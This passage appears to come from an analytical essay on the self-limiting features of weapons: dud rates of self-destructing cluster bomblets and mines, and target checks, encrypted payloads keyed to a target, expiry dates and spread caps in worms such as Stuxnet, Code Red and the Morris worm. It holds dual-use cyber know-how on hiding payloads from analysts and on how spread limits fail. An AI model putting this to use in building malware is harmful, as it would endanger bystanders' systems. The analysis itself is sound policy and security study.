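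The self-destruct device may have helped more in Lebanon. About half the duds there had armed, so both the impact fuze and the device had failed in roughly 5% of all bomblets. If the device failed about a quarter of the time, as in Norway, it was needed in some 19% of all bomblets and destroyed 14% of the total. Without it, about 24% would have been duds. That is close to the 25% that the mine action centre in South Lebanon considered realistic for all the bomblets fired there, most of which had no self-destruct device.

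By this estimate, the M85's self-destruct device cut the number of duds by more than half, but the dud rate was still ten times the 1% target. The estimate is rough because it relies on those 35 Norwegian cases. King and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the M85's advantage over older bomblets came from the device.

### Scatterable mines in Kuwait

US forces reported using about 118,000 scatterable mines in the 1991 Gulf War. Nearly all were Gators, which aircraft drop in canisters that mix anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. The Pentagon said self-destruction was 99.99% reliable, so about 12 should have failed. Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), the contractor that cleared one of seven sectors in Kuwait, reported finding 1,977 failed mines.

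The Department of Defense objected that CMS, the contractor, had misidentified some of the ordnance. CMS listed 746 artillery-fired anti-tank mines called RAAM, although US forces had fired only 432. GAO could not resolve this discrepancy. It replied that the department had offered no alternative data, and that the department's own manager for mines had visited CMS and found its work thorough.

The objection gives good reason to distrust the RAAM count, but the Gator count still contradicts the 99.99% figure. Even excluding all artillery-fired mines, CMS found 1,046 dud Gators in a single sector, which is 0.9% of the 116,770 that US aircraft reported dropping. Some Pentagon experts suggested that US forces had used many thousands more mines than they reported, but for 1,046 duds to be 0.01% of the total, aircraft would have had to drop over ten million Gators. US forces took only 2.2 million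 mines of all types to the war.

A better explanation is that the two sides were counting different things. In Gator trials, about 97% of the anti-tank mines and 95% of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing armed. At those rates, about 4,000 of the Gators dropped in 1991 would not have armed. If their self-destruct timers never started, they would have remained as duds without affecting the reliability figure for armed mines.

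A later trial of Volcano, a dispenser that throws mines from a vehicle or helicopter, fits this explanation. Of 564 mines, 66 failed in some way, including 24 that had not armed, six that exploded early, one that exploded late and only one dud that the testers classed as hazardous.

The limiter in an armed mine therefore probably works much better than one would infer from the count of duds, but 99.99% reliability still looks too high. In its field manual, the Army expected 2 to 5% of scatterable mines to fail to self-destruct as intended, and an Army study in 2000 found dud rates of over 7% and over 10% for two versions of the RAAM.

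The timers also helped US troops less than they could have. The Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without recording them, according to an Army report quoted by GAO, and ground units later found themselves manoeuvring through the minefields. Troops can't use a 15-day timer to judge when ground is safe if they don't know when it started. Disposal teams waited 22 days, the longest setting plus a 50% margin, and then normally blew up any remaining mines in place.

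### Why trials look better than wars

Ground conditions are one cause of the gap. Norway fired its bomblets onto hard gravel, where the impact fuze works well and the self-destruct device is seldom needed. Soft soil and vegetation cushion the impact, so more bomblets depend on the device. Uneven terrain, snow and sand cause similar problems for scatterable mines, and between 5% and 15% of these mines come to rest on their edges.

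Crews under fire may also set a fuze wrongly, and ammunition deteriorates in storage. The force of firing causes failures too. In Norway, the M85's failure rate averaged 1.11% but rose to 1.47% at the most powerful charge, which makes the shell spin faster. Some bomblets had jammed or broken as they left the shell, and others had collided in the air.

These causes don't fully explain the result in Lebanon. The ground there was mostly hard, the ammunition had been stored properly, and King and colleagues describe the conditions as favourable. They identify many faults in the duds they examined but don't measure how much each contributed. Most of the tenfold gap between Norway and Lebanon has no measured cause, so it is difficult to say how a trial would have to change to predict the field result.

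One reply from manufacturers and armed forces is to count only "hazardous" duds, meaning those that have armed, which gives a claimed rate of 0.06% for the M85. This is a fair way to judge the self-destruct device, which can't act on an unarmed bomblet. But it understates the danger, because tests showed that forces like those of rough handling or transport could arm an unarmed M85 and then set it off.

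Another reply is to cite very large trials. The Pentagon told GAO that tests of almost 67,000 self-destructing mines over 14 years had left no live mines on a proving ground. Officials put the chance of an anti-personnel mine remaining active after its set period at 6 in a million, according to The Washington Times (2020). No failures in 67,000 trials gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 22,000. Demonstrating 6 in a million by trials alone would take about 500,000 mines with no failures. The lower figure must therefore depend on further tests or on multiplying the failure rates of separate mechanisms, which would miss a defect they share.

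Governments also argue that the technology has improved, as Lithuania did when it gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the cluster munition treaty. Norwegian People's Aid replied in its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), published with a new release of the M85 study, that no cluster munition on the market or in development changes the study's main conclusions. Neither statement includes trial results for newer designs. The charity's other argument doesn't depend on such results: even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds in South Lebanon, because Israel fired some four million bomblets.

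### Treaties that give the timer little credit

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines whether or not they self-destruct, but does not cover anti-vehicle mines. A self-destruct timer limits how long a mine is dangerous, but not whom it kills in that time. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, makes this argument, noting that an anti-personnel mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

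The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, counts self-destruction toward an exemption only in combination with other features. It exempts a weapon that carries fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The M85 meets almost none of these criteria. The negotiators chose features that an inspector can check by opening the weapon. A maximum failure rate would have required trials, and trials had poorly predicted how the M85 would perform in war.

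Both treaties have lost members since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Ottawa Convention. Ukraine tried to suspend its obligations, but the other parties affirmed that the convention doesn't allow this, according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

The United States belongs to neither treaty, and its policy relies heavily on built-in timers. In 2020 the first Trump administration allowed commanders to use self-destructing mines anywhere. The Biden administration restricted anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula in 2022, but in late 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine. According to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Cites Changing Russian Tactics as Reason for Reversing Landmine Policy* (2024), Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, said Ukraine needed to slow Russian assaults now led by soldiers on foot.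 The Stimson Center warned that the United States had last produced anti-personnel mines in 1997 and that their failure rates were often unknown.

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the Biden rules in a memo of 2 December 2025. The Pentagon's interim policy (Department of War, 2025) again has no geographic limits. Every activated mine must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and must have a back-up self-deactivation feature. This is stricter than Amended Protocol II in one respect, since it also covers anti-vehicle mines and all mines laid by hand. The policy calls for regular checks on the reliability of both features in the stockpile, but sets no maximum failure rate of its own. Hegseth asked for a new policy within 90 days, with the interim rules to remain in force until he signed one.

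According to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group that opposes land mines, weapons experts reported in March 2026 that the United States had dropped scatterable anti-tank mines of this kind over a village near Shiraz in Iran. If so, it was the first major US use of anti-tank mines since 1991. FCNL points out that the self-destruct feature itself endangers villagers, because the mines can explode hours or days after landing.

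Sampson (2026) reports in *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* that the Army is also testing an autonomous version of its Volcano minelayer, which can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres. If 2 to 5% fail to self-destruct, as the Army's 1998 manual expected, each full load would leave 19 to 48 mines to clear.

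## Target checks in cyber payloads

Before a program releases its payload, a target check compares facts about the machine it has reached with a stored description of the intended target. Programmers also call this a fingerprint check. A program can read thousands of such facts, while the fuze of a mine measures little more than weight or magnetism. A more detailed description matches fewer wrong machines, but the author has to know more about the target in advance.

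### From network addresses to serial numbers

| What the program checks | What it can tell | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Roughly which country or organisation connects the machine to the internet | Whose machine it is |
| Language or time zone | How somebody set the machine up | Where it is, or who owns it |
| Software and version | What work the machine probably does | Which of the product's customers owns it |
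| Attached hardware | What equipment the machine controls | Whether another site has the same equipment |
| Serial numbers | Which individual device this is | What else depends on it |

A check on network addresses would place an employee in Oslo in Germany if she works through her company's gateway in Frankfurt. Language settings can also indicate the wrong country. According to Raymond and colleagues, the first version of the Conficker worm checked for both Ukrainian keyboard layouts and Ukrainian network addresses, and skipped any computer with either one. If each check misses one Ukrainian computer in ten, and the misses are independent, the worm would wrongly infect only one Ukrainian computer in a hundred. But the rule would also spare a Ukrainian student's laptop in Toronto, and it left computers in the rest of the world open to infection.

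In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP used a country check to choose victims rather than to spare them. Its program included a wiper, which destroys data. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the wiper ran if the computer's time zone and locale corresponded to Iran, but the analysis by Aikido, the security company whose researcher described the attack, shows that either setting was enough. Accepting either of two signs made Conficker's exclusion more reliable, but here it lets the check match computers outside Iran, such as a laptop in Los Angeles with Iranian Persian as its language.

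The check was also a weak limit, because on server clusters outside Iran the program installed a back door instead of wiping the data. The wiper was short-lived and its actual damage is unconfirmed, according to Particle.news' *TeamPCP Deploys Iran-Targeted Wiper Through Kubernetes and ICP Canisters*.

Checking which software is installed gives a more direct indication of what a target does. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a sabotage program from 2005. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it tampered with the results of high-precision calculation software and spread itself so that computers across a whole facility would make the same errors. Repeating a calculation on a colleague's computer would then give the same wrong answer. According to SecurityWeek, fast16 used stored rules to alter other programs' code, and SentinelOne found evidence that the United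 States may have developed it.

ThreatCluster's *Discovery of Sabotage Malware 'fast16' Predating Stuxnet* lists three targeted programs: LS-DYNA 970, PKPM and MOHID. LS-DYNA simulates impacts and explosions, and car makers use it for crash tests, so its presence doesn't show whether a site is a weapons laboratory or a car factory. Reversemode (2026), an independent analysis, describes it as plausible that Iran used LS-DYNA in its nuclear work and that fast16 targeted that work. Without a confirmed victim, it is impossible to say how well the check selected its targets.

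### What Stuxnet looked for

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of a check on attached hardware. Its target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed. Programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers, run the machinery. Symantec, a security company, took the later versions of the program apart in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). Before those versions sabotaged anything, they required:

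1. a 32-bit version of Windows from a fixed list;
2. a date no later than 24 June 2012;
3. Step 7, the Siemens software with which engineers program the controllers;
4. a particular model of Siemens controller, the S7-315-2, with a particular network module;
5. at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, made by Fararo Paya of Tehran or Vacon of Finland;
6. motors running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz (Hz) for about 13 days.

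The last condition excludes sites that merely have the same equipment. A waterworks could easily own 40 Vacon converters and the right controller, and so pass the equipment check, but it would fail the speed check because its pumps would run close to the mains frequency of 50 or 60 Hz. The two checks also use different evidence, since the first reads a stored configuration and the second monitors how the motors run.

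If every condition held, Stuxnet briefly raised the motors' maximum frequency to 1,410 Hz, then let normal operation resume. About 27 days later, it slowed the motors to 2 Hz before bringing them back up. During the sabotage, it showed the plant's operators normal readings recorded earlier.

An older version of Stuxnet had an even more specific check. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, dates this version to November 2007 or earlier, because somebody submitted a copy to a malware scanning service that month. It attacked a larger controller, the S7-417, and closed valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. To find the right valves, it read the labels that engineers had given their equipment. For example, the label PV-A21-8-160 identifies a valve in module A21, cascade 8 (a group of centrifuges connected in stages), at centrifuge 160.

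The program accepted only module names from A21 to A28, which match names publicly associated with Natanz. It expected 15 stages and 164 centrifuges in total, with a set maximum for each stage. It then rated up to 18 cascades and chose the six highest-scoring ones. It also waited to attack until the plant was running steadily. One requirement was that a single cascade had run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297.

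### How Stuxnet spread

The older version was more restrained in its spread as well as in its choice of target.

| | Version 0.5 | Versions 1.x |
|---|---|---|
| Routes of spread | Step 7 project files only | Project files, USB sticks, shared network folders, Siemens database servers, Windows flaws |
| Stop date for new infections | 4 July 2009 | 24 June 2012 |
| Controller attacked | S7-417 | S7-315-2 |
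| Method of sabotage | Closing valves | Changing motor speeds |

Version 0.5 spread only when somebody carried an infected Step 7 project on a removable drive or sent it to a colleague. It used a flaw in Siemens's software but none in Windows. Versions 1.x kept this route and added several that needed less help from people. One used a flaw that ran the program when somebody opened a USB stick's folder. McDonald and colleagues date the first of these versions to 22 June 2009, 12 days before version 0.5 was due to stop spreading.

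Symantec suggests that the attackers may have needed a self-copying program because the computers used to program controllers are seldom connected to a network. The added ways of spreading made it more likely that a copy would reach such a computer, but also that copies would end up elsewhere.

Stuxnet versions 1.x had two counters to limit their spread by USB stick, and sources disagree about whether these worked. Raymond and colleagues, citing an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier, write that Stuxnet should have deleted itself from a stick after three infections, and deleted itself after 21 days, but that these controls were "non-functional". Symantec's analysts, working from the code, describe narrower rules. Stuxnet removed its files from a stick once that stick had infected three computers, and an infected computer stopped infecting new sticks after 21 days. The computer itself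 stayed infected, and neither rule limited Stuxnet's spread over networks.

Symantec's account is more convincing because Stuxnet could have spread just as widely with both counters working. Suppose that each infected computer infects one new stick within its 21 days, and that each stick infects three computers. Starting from a single computer, the total after ten rounds is:

1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573

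USB infections would die out only if every three infected computers infected, on average, fewer than one new stick. Limiting how many computers each stick can infect therefore doesn't limit the total number of infections, and wide spread isn't evidence that the counters failed.

There is only weak evidence that the counters limited the program's spread. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Most of the chains were linear, with each computer infecting just one other. Symantec attributes this partly to the counters but more to gaps in its sample. The 12,000 infections covered 1,800 network domains, so the program had clearly escaped the organisations where it started.

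Accounts also differ on what the 2012 date stopped. *The Day The Stuxnet Died*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, says Stuxnet stopped infecting USB sticks on that date. It gives separate cutoff dates for two ways of spreading over networks, 1 June 2011 for a flaw in Windows's printer service and January 2030 for a flaw in its file-sharing service. On that description, Stuxnet could have kept spreading over networks for years.

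But Symantec found the 2012 date in the installer too, which checked the date twice and quit if it had passed. A copy that crossed a network in 2013 would therefore have failed to install on the next machine if that machine's clock was right. The date stopped new infections by every route, so Securelist describes only part of its effect. Neither analysis describes a routine that removed existing infections when the date arrived.

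Stuxnet 0.5 was programmed to stop contacting its control servers on 11 January 2009 but to keep spreading until 4 July. For almost six months, it could make new copies of itself that its operators could no longer update through those servers.

### Infections and damage

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers by monitoring traffic to Stuxnet's control servers. About 60% were in Iran, and the rest were in more than 150 other countries, including Indonesia, India and the United States. The true total was higher, because Symantec couldn't count computers without an internet connection and Iran seems to have started blocking the traffic on 22 August.

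The only known physical damage was at Natanz, and even that is hard to measure. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, points out that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers were infected. His *To kill a centrifuge* adds that the problems international inspectors recorded at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

A cyber weapon can be used discriminately only if its operator can direct it at chosen targets and its use against them causes as little significant harm as possible to everything else. On one favourable assessment, Stuxnet met both conditions, since it appeared in many countries but destroyed equipment in only one plant.

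The case that Stuxnet's payload meets the first condition is strong, but the number of infections overstates the evidence. Most of the 100,000 infected computers had no industrial controller attached, so Stuxnet never reached the converter check on them. Only the sites that used the right Siemens controllers for something else really tested the checks, and their number is unknown but much smaller. If all 100,000 computers had tested every check without one wrong release, the rate of false continues would be below about 1 in 33,000, with 95% confidence, but the smaller number of sites supports only a weaker bound.

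One part of Stuxnet also lacked a proper target check. Versions 1.x still contained unfinished code for the S7-417, the controller that version 0.5 had attacked. According to Symantec, when an engineer updated any S7-417 from an infected computer, Stuxnet wrote blocks of its own code to the controller and altered its configuration data. Unlike the finished attack, this routine didn't first check that data for particular values. The added blocks never ran because a function they needed was missing.

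However, if the controller already held a data block with the number that Stuxnet used, Stuxnet could overwrite three values in it and disrupt whatever the controller was running. No such accident is known. Raymond and colleagues therefore slightly overstate Stuxnet's safety when they describe it as inert on devices that didn't match its target configuration.

Whether Stuxnet met the second condition depends on which harms count as significant. Its operators could use its back door to run any code on an infected computer that was online, until defenders redirected the control servers' addresses. Owners also had to remove the program, and the safe way to do that is to erase the disk and reinstall everything. If that took four hours per machine, cleaning 100,000 machines would take more than 200 years of full-time work. Most of that work would have fallen on people with no connection to uranium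 enrichment. Symantec called the infections of their computers "noticeable collateral damage".

The spread also harmed the operation by exposing Stuxnet. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian security company, reported it in June 2010, and by August Symantec had publicly explained how the worm could hide code on a controller.

The claim that Stuxnet stayed targeted is therefore reasonable for its payload, apart from the leftover code. It is much weaker for the program as a whole, because it holds only if tens of thousands of compromised computers are considered insignificant. Version 0.5 shows that the attackers had a more restrained method, although McDonald and colleagues infer from the later redesign that this method may not have fully achieved the attackers' goals.

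### What depends on the target

Even a perfect target check would examine only the machine it runs on, so it could miss harm to others who depend on that machine. Suppose an attacker wants to disable a foreign ministry's mail server, which the health ministry also uses. The check correctly identifies the server, and the payload destroys it for both ministries.

A payload may damage a machine that both a military system and a hospital system depend on. The program can identify that machine down to its serial number without collecting any information about the hospital system. Under the law of war, the attacker has to judge whether the expected harm to the hospital system would be excessive compared with the military advantage of disabling the military system. That requires a map of the connections, which somebody has to draw before the attack or the program has to build as it explores.

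Partial damage to I can be worse for B than the destruction of I. Programmers usually plan for a lost connection, so B's software may switch to a back-up when I disappears. The software is less likely to detect that I is sending late or corrupted data. In this respect, a program like fast16, which quietly falsifies results, is more dangerous to bystanders than a wiper.

One way to protect hospitals would be to label their systems. Governments could publish the network addresses of protected systems, or hospitals could store a standard file in an agreed place, and weapons would check for either. Stuxnet had a similar check for private use. It didn't install itself on a computer if a certain Windows registry entry held the value 19790509, which Symantec took to be a "do not infect" marker.

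Labels would be easy to abuse. An army could put one on a command system, just as it could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. A program that searches for the label may reveal itself to the defenders, and a public list of protected addresses could draw attention to military computers nearby. Labelling military systems instead would give enemies a list of targets.

The designer also has to decide whether the program should stop when a machine matches the target description but carries a protective label. If it stops, defenders have a reason to put false labels on military machines. If it continues, the label won't protect the hospitals that need it most, those that the attacker's intelligence has mistaken for military sites.

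### Payloads that only the target can unlock

Stuxnet's target checks are conditional statements that run the payload only if the machine matches a description. Anyone with a copy can read the description and the payload, and can remove the check. A programming error could have the same effect.

James Riordan and Bruce Schneier described a stronger method in *Environmental Key Generation Towards Clueless Agents* (1998). In environmental keying, the author encrypts the payload with a key derived from data on the intended target, and leaves the key out of the program. On each machine it reaches, the program collects the same kind of data and calculates:

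K = H(data)

Here K is the key and H is a hash function, which turns any input into a string of fixed length and is impractical to reverse. The program then tries to decrypt the payload with K, which produces working code on the intended machine and gibberish on any other. Removing a comparison from the program doesn't unlock the payload, because the program doesn't contain the information needed to decrypt it.

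Gauss, a spying program discovered in 2012, used this method. According to Raymond and colleagues, it collected details of the system path and installed software, calculated a hash from them and tried it as the key. When they wrote in 2013, researchers had not decrypted the payload. Symantec could list Stuxnet's conditions one by one, but nobody studying Gauss could determine which configuration it targeted or what the payload would do there. Keying therefore also prevents outsiders from judging whether the payload is properly limited, and it doesn't restrict the program's spread.

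A payload encrypted with a key made from target data is poorly protected if that data is easy to guess. Someone with a copy of the program can try likely values until the payload decrypts. At a billion guesses a second, they would find a key made from a country setting immediately, because there are only a few hundred possibilities. Trying every ten-digit serial number would take ten seconds. Trying every combination of two unrelated serial numbers would take more than 3,000 years, but manufacturers often number their products in sequence, which shortens the search considerably. A longer encryption key doesn't help if it is made from data with few possible values.

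Keying also produces more false stops than a tolerant if-test. Changing one character of the input changes the whole hash, so renaming a folder could lock the payload permanently. Stuxnet's requirement of at least 33 converters has no simple equivalent in keying, because counts of 33, 34 and 40 would produce three different keys.

IBM researchers demonstrated one way around this in 2018 with DeepLocker, which used a neural network to derive the key from a camera image. Different pictures of the same person gave the same key, so the payload stayed locked until that person's face appeared in front of the computer. The drawback of this tolerance is that a neural network can mistake one face for another. DeepLocker was a research demonstration, not a weapon found in use.

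### When the description is out of date or wrong

Stuxnet 0.5 needed so much detail about its target that it was especially vulnerable to changes at the plant. Langner argues that any change to the plant's configuration could have made the attack fail, or crashed the program in a way that Iranian engineers would quickly notice. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have caused a false stop.

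McDonald and colleagues found that Stuxnet 0.5 repeated its target check whenever engineers loaded a new configuration onto the controller. This was a sensible precaution against attacking a plant that had changed. The check couldn't update the payload's description of its target, so it could only stop an attack that might otherwise have continued by mistake.

The check in versions 1.x was less strict. It counted converters by manufacturer and ignored the names and layout of the cascades, so engineers could rearrange the centrifuges without changing the result. It would also have matched equipment at many more sites, so the check on motor speed mattered more.

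The information behind these checks was probably months old by the time they ran. Symantec suggests that the attackers needed the plant's design documents and a replica on which to test their code, and estimates that the full cycle may have taken six months. On average, a version first infected a targeted organisation 19 days after it was completed. Once it reached a controller, Stuxnet monitored the motors for about 13 days before it acted. These periods add up to about seven months, not counting the time Stuxnet took to spread from the first infected computer to the plant.

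Software can change faster than an industrial plant, so a rule written to alter LS-DYNA 970 may no longer match anything once the customer installs the next release.

Outdated information mostly causes false stops, because few machines will match a description that no longer fits the target. Information that was wrong from the start is more dangerous. If an intelligence report mixes up two factories and lists the serial numbers of a civilian plant's controllers as those of a weapons plant, a check on serial numbers would spare the weapons plant and release the payload in the civilian one. A coarser check might have failed to match either plant.

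## Expiry dates and spread limits in self-copying code

A target check can keep a payload dormant on the wrong machines, but it does little to stop copies from reaching them. Programmers have restrained the copying itself mainly with expiry dates and spread limits. After its expiry date, a program stops spreading, running or firing its payload. A spread limit caps how often or how far the program copies itself.

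### What a date can stop

A program applies an expiry date by comparing the clock of the machine it is on with a stored date. The effect depends on which function the date controls. If it stops only the copying, existing copies keep running, and if it stops only the payload, the program may go on spreading. Self-deletion stops both, but it doesn't undo changes the program has already made to the machine.

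| Program | Date | What the date stopped | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 20th of each month | Copying, until the 1st of the next month | A payload that started the same day |
| Code Red II | 1 October 2001 | Copying, permanently | Back doors |
| Welchia | 1 January 2004 | The whole program, which deleted itself | Copies on machines that nobody restarted |
| Mydoom.A | 12 February 2004 | Copying | Open network ports |

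Mydoom.A shows that an expiry date may achieve little. Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) marked the worm's departure on the day it was due to stop copying itself. But the ports it had opened on infected machines stayed open and were attracting new malicious programs, according to Internet News' *MyDoom Ends but Open Ports Attracting Mutants*.

### Code Red's monthly pause

Code Red spread in July 2001 through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Moore, Shannon and Brown tracked it in *Code-Red* by recording the traffic that infected machines sent to unused internet addresses. From the 1st to the 19th of each month, every copy probed random addresses for more servers to infect. From the 20th to the 28th, it stopped copying itself and instead flooded a White House web address with traffic, then lay dormant.

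The first version barely spread because a bug made every copy try the same addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours. It stopped copying itself at midnight UTC, as it was designed to.

The stop came too late to make much difference to the total, because the worm had already infected most of the servers it would reach a few hours before midnight. An expiry date set in days can't limit the size of an outbreak that spreads this fast. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) estimates that early in the outbreak each infected server infected about 1.8 others an hour, which doubles the number of infected servers every 23 minutes.

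Code Red returned on 1 August, and Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of that day. Staniford and colleagues attribute its survival to machines with inaccurate clocks, which kept it running on days when it should have been inactive.

Analysts disagreed about whether the dormant copies also woke up. Chien (2001) wrote on the security mailing list Bugtraq that old infections went into an infinite sleep, but that a single new infection on the 1st would expose every unpatched machine again. Paul (2001) ran the worm on a test machine and reported that it woke up.

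The timing of the August outbreak supports Chien. In the growth model that Staniford and colleagues use, new infections peak when the worm has reached half of the vulnerable machines. If *n* machines are spreading it at midnight, and each finds 0.7 others an hour, the rate they measured that day, the peak comes after:

t = ln(275,000 / n) / 0.7 hours

New infections peaked between 14:00 and 15:00 UTC, which gives an *n* of about 10. The estimate is sensitive to the growth rate, since a rate of 0.6 would give about 50 and a rate of 0.8 about 3. If even 1% of the machines infected in July had resumed spreading the worm at midnight, the peak would have come at about 06:00, so nearly all the old copies must have stayed dormant or disappeared when people restarted their machines. It took at most a few dozen machines with wrong clocks, or someone releasing the worm again, to restart the spread.

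The pause gave owners time to install Microsoft's patch, but most didn't install it before the worm returned. Staniford and colleagues inferred from the slower growth in August that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the servers. Moore and colleagues have better evidence, because they probed a random sample of the servers infected in July every day. They found that only 32% had the patch before the worm returned, and that the share then rose to 64%.

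### A date that was final

Code Red II, an unrelated worm released on 4 August 2001, used the same flaw as the original Code Red to attack the same population of servers. It was programmed to stop permanently on 1 October. Staniford and colleagues report that it "died by design" on that date, while the original Code Red returned every month and grew stronger each time. They didn't know why it grew stronger, but suggested that people were adding new vulnerable servers.

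A worm with a recurring expiry date can start spreading again from a single surviving copy. If the date is final, a copy that survives on a machine with a slow clock can spread only to other machines with slow clocks, because it stops wherever the clock is right.

The final date did not remove the back door that Code Red II had installed on each server to let anyone run any code. Nimda, a worm that appeared that September, looked for those back doors as one of at least five ways to spread.

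The expiry date also stopped working once somebody edited it. In March 2003 a variant called CodeRed.F appeared. F-Secure's *Worm:W32/CodeRed.F* says it differed from Code Red II by two bytes, which allowed it to spread forever. A researcher quoted in Fisher's *Code Red II Variant on the Prowl* said the new date was actually about 30,000 years away. The researcher had seen only 20 infections at that point. A week later Johannes Ullrich, who monitored internet scanning, was tracking about twice as many sources of web server scans as usual. In a message forwarded by McBurnett (2003), he called the new variant the likely reason.

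### Welchia's self-removal

Welchia, also called Nachi, is the best evidence that an expiry date can work. It appeared in August 2003, removed the Blaster worm from the machines it infected and tried to install the Microsoft patch that would keep Blaster out. It still did harm, because it searched for machines by sending out large numbers of pings, short messages that check whether an address is in use. The traffic caused "severe disruptions" inside large companies, according to a Symantec alert reported in Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*.

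Welchia's author programmed the worm to remove itself starting on 1 January 2004. Two network operators described the result that month on a professional mailing list. On Lewinski's network, Welchia had accounted for about half of incoming traffic flows, but ping traffic had returned to its pre-worm level by 16 January (Lewinski, 2004). In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, Van Dussen (2004) estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30% of infected machines, and that the worm had removed itself from the rest when they restarted after the New Year.

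If Van Dussen was right, the expiry date removed two to four times as many copies as people did. He didn't explain his estimate, but his own network's traffic had also returned to normal, and such a sharp drop in early January is hard to attribute to administrators. In February, the eWeek column *Next-Generation Nachi Worm Offers Political Message* said the original worm was still in the wild but gave no figure. Both accounts can be true, since a machine would have kept its copy if its clock was slow or nobody restarted it. The date also came more than four months after the worm appeared, so it ended the disruption only after most of it had happened.

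### The Morris worm

Most of the harm from the Morris worm of 1988 came from a flaw in the most basic spread limit, the check for whether a machine was already infected.

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the worm on the evening of 2 November, using a computer at MIT to disguise where it came from. It broke into Sun-3 and VAX computers through flaws in ordinary network services, including sendmail, a program that handles email. On each machine it checked whether a copy was already running and, if so, was supposed to leave the machine alone.

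Morris expected administrators to immunise their computers by programming them to answer falsely that the worm was already present. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, which draws on court documents, he therefore made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer.

With a strict check, an infected machine gains no further copies, however many times other machines try to infect it. Morris's override ignored the check about one time in seven, so *n* attempts add about *n*/7 copies, and 70 attempts leave about 10 extra copies on a machine that should have had one. Every extra copy also attacked other machines, so further attempts came faster. Morris's error was to choose a rate per attempt without allowing for the number of attempts. A one-in-seven chance of wrongly continuing might be tolerable for a missile that checks once, but the worm's check ran repeatedly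 on busy machines.

Morris's worm got the same answer from infected machines and from immunised machines that falsely reported an infection, so any rule that overrode the false replies also put extra copies on machines that were already infected.

Within hours, computers had slowed to a small fraction of their usual speed and email was backing up. Restarting a machine helped for only a few minutes before new copies overloaded it again. At 00:34 on 3 November, about six and a half hours after the release, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted a warning: "There may be a virus loose on the Internet."

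The worm contained no code to destroy files, so the damage consisted of lost computing time and the work of removing it. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* reports that it reached thousands of machines and disrupted normal activity for many days. Paxson's *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* (2005) says it infected 6 to 10% of the machines on the internet. Eichin and Rochlis's *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989) gives the total number of hosts as 60,000, so that share would be 3,600 to 6,000 machines. The federal appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 put the cost of dealing with the worm at from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

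### Why a cap on each copy need not cap the total

Even a perfect check for existing copies limits only the number of copies per machine. To limit the number of machines, an author might cap how many targets each copy may try. Suppose that each copy tries *k* machines and infects each one with probability *p*. On average it makes *kp* new copies, those make (*kp*)² between them, and so on. Counting the first machine, the expected total is:

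1 + kp + (kp)² + (kp)³ + … = 1 / (1 − kp), if kp is less than 1

If *kp* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. With *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.3, *kp* is 0.9 and the expected total is 10 machines. With *p* = 0.35, *kp* is 1.05 and the total is unbounded. The outbreak then ends only by chance or when the worm runs out of vulnerable machines. The author chooses *k*, but *p* depends on how many other people have patched their computers, so misjudging *p* by five percentage points can remove the limit.

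Trials may not reveal the mistake. At *p* = 0.35, an outbreak still has an 86% chance of dying out, because the first few copies may all fail. In ten trials on separate networks, every outbreak would die out about 23% of the time, and the author could wrongly conclude that the cap works. Outbreaks can also exceed the expected total. At *p* = 0.3, the expected total is 10 machines but the standard deviation is about 25, so most outbreaks stay very small and a few become several times larger than the average.

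*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, by Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, uses this kind of model, called a branching process, to design a defence that contains a worm in its early stages. Code Red infected servers at about 359,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, so a random probe succeeded about once in 12,000 attempts. To keep *kp* below 1, a cap would have had to stop each copy before its 12,000th probe. At the 11 probes a second that Moore and colleagues observed, a copy would have reached that number in about 18 minutes.

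A limit that copies inherit caps the total number of infected machines. If each copy records how many steps separate it from the original, and copying stops after four steps, then with *k* = 3 the total can't exceed 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 machines, whatever the value of *p*. Stuxnet's counters on USB sticks did not set an inherited limit. With an inherited limit, a worm meant for one isolated machine may run out of steps before it gets there.

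### Worms that estimate their own progress

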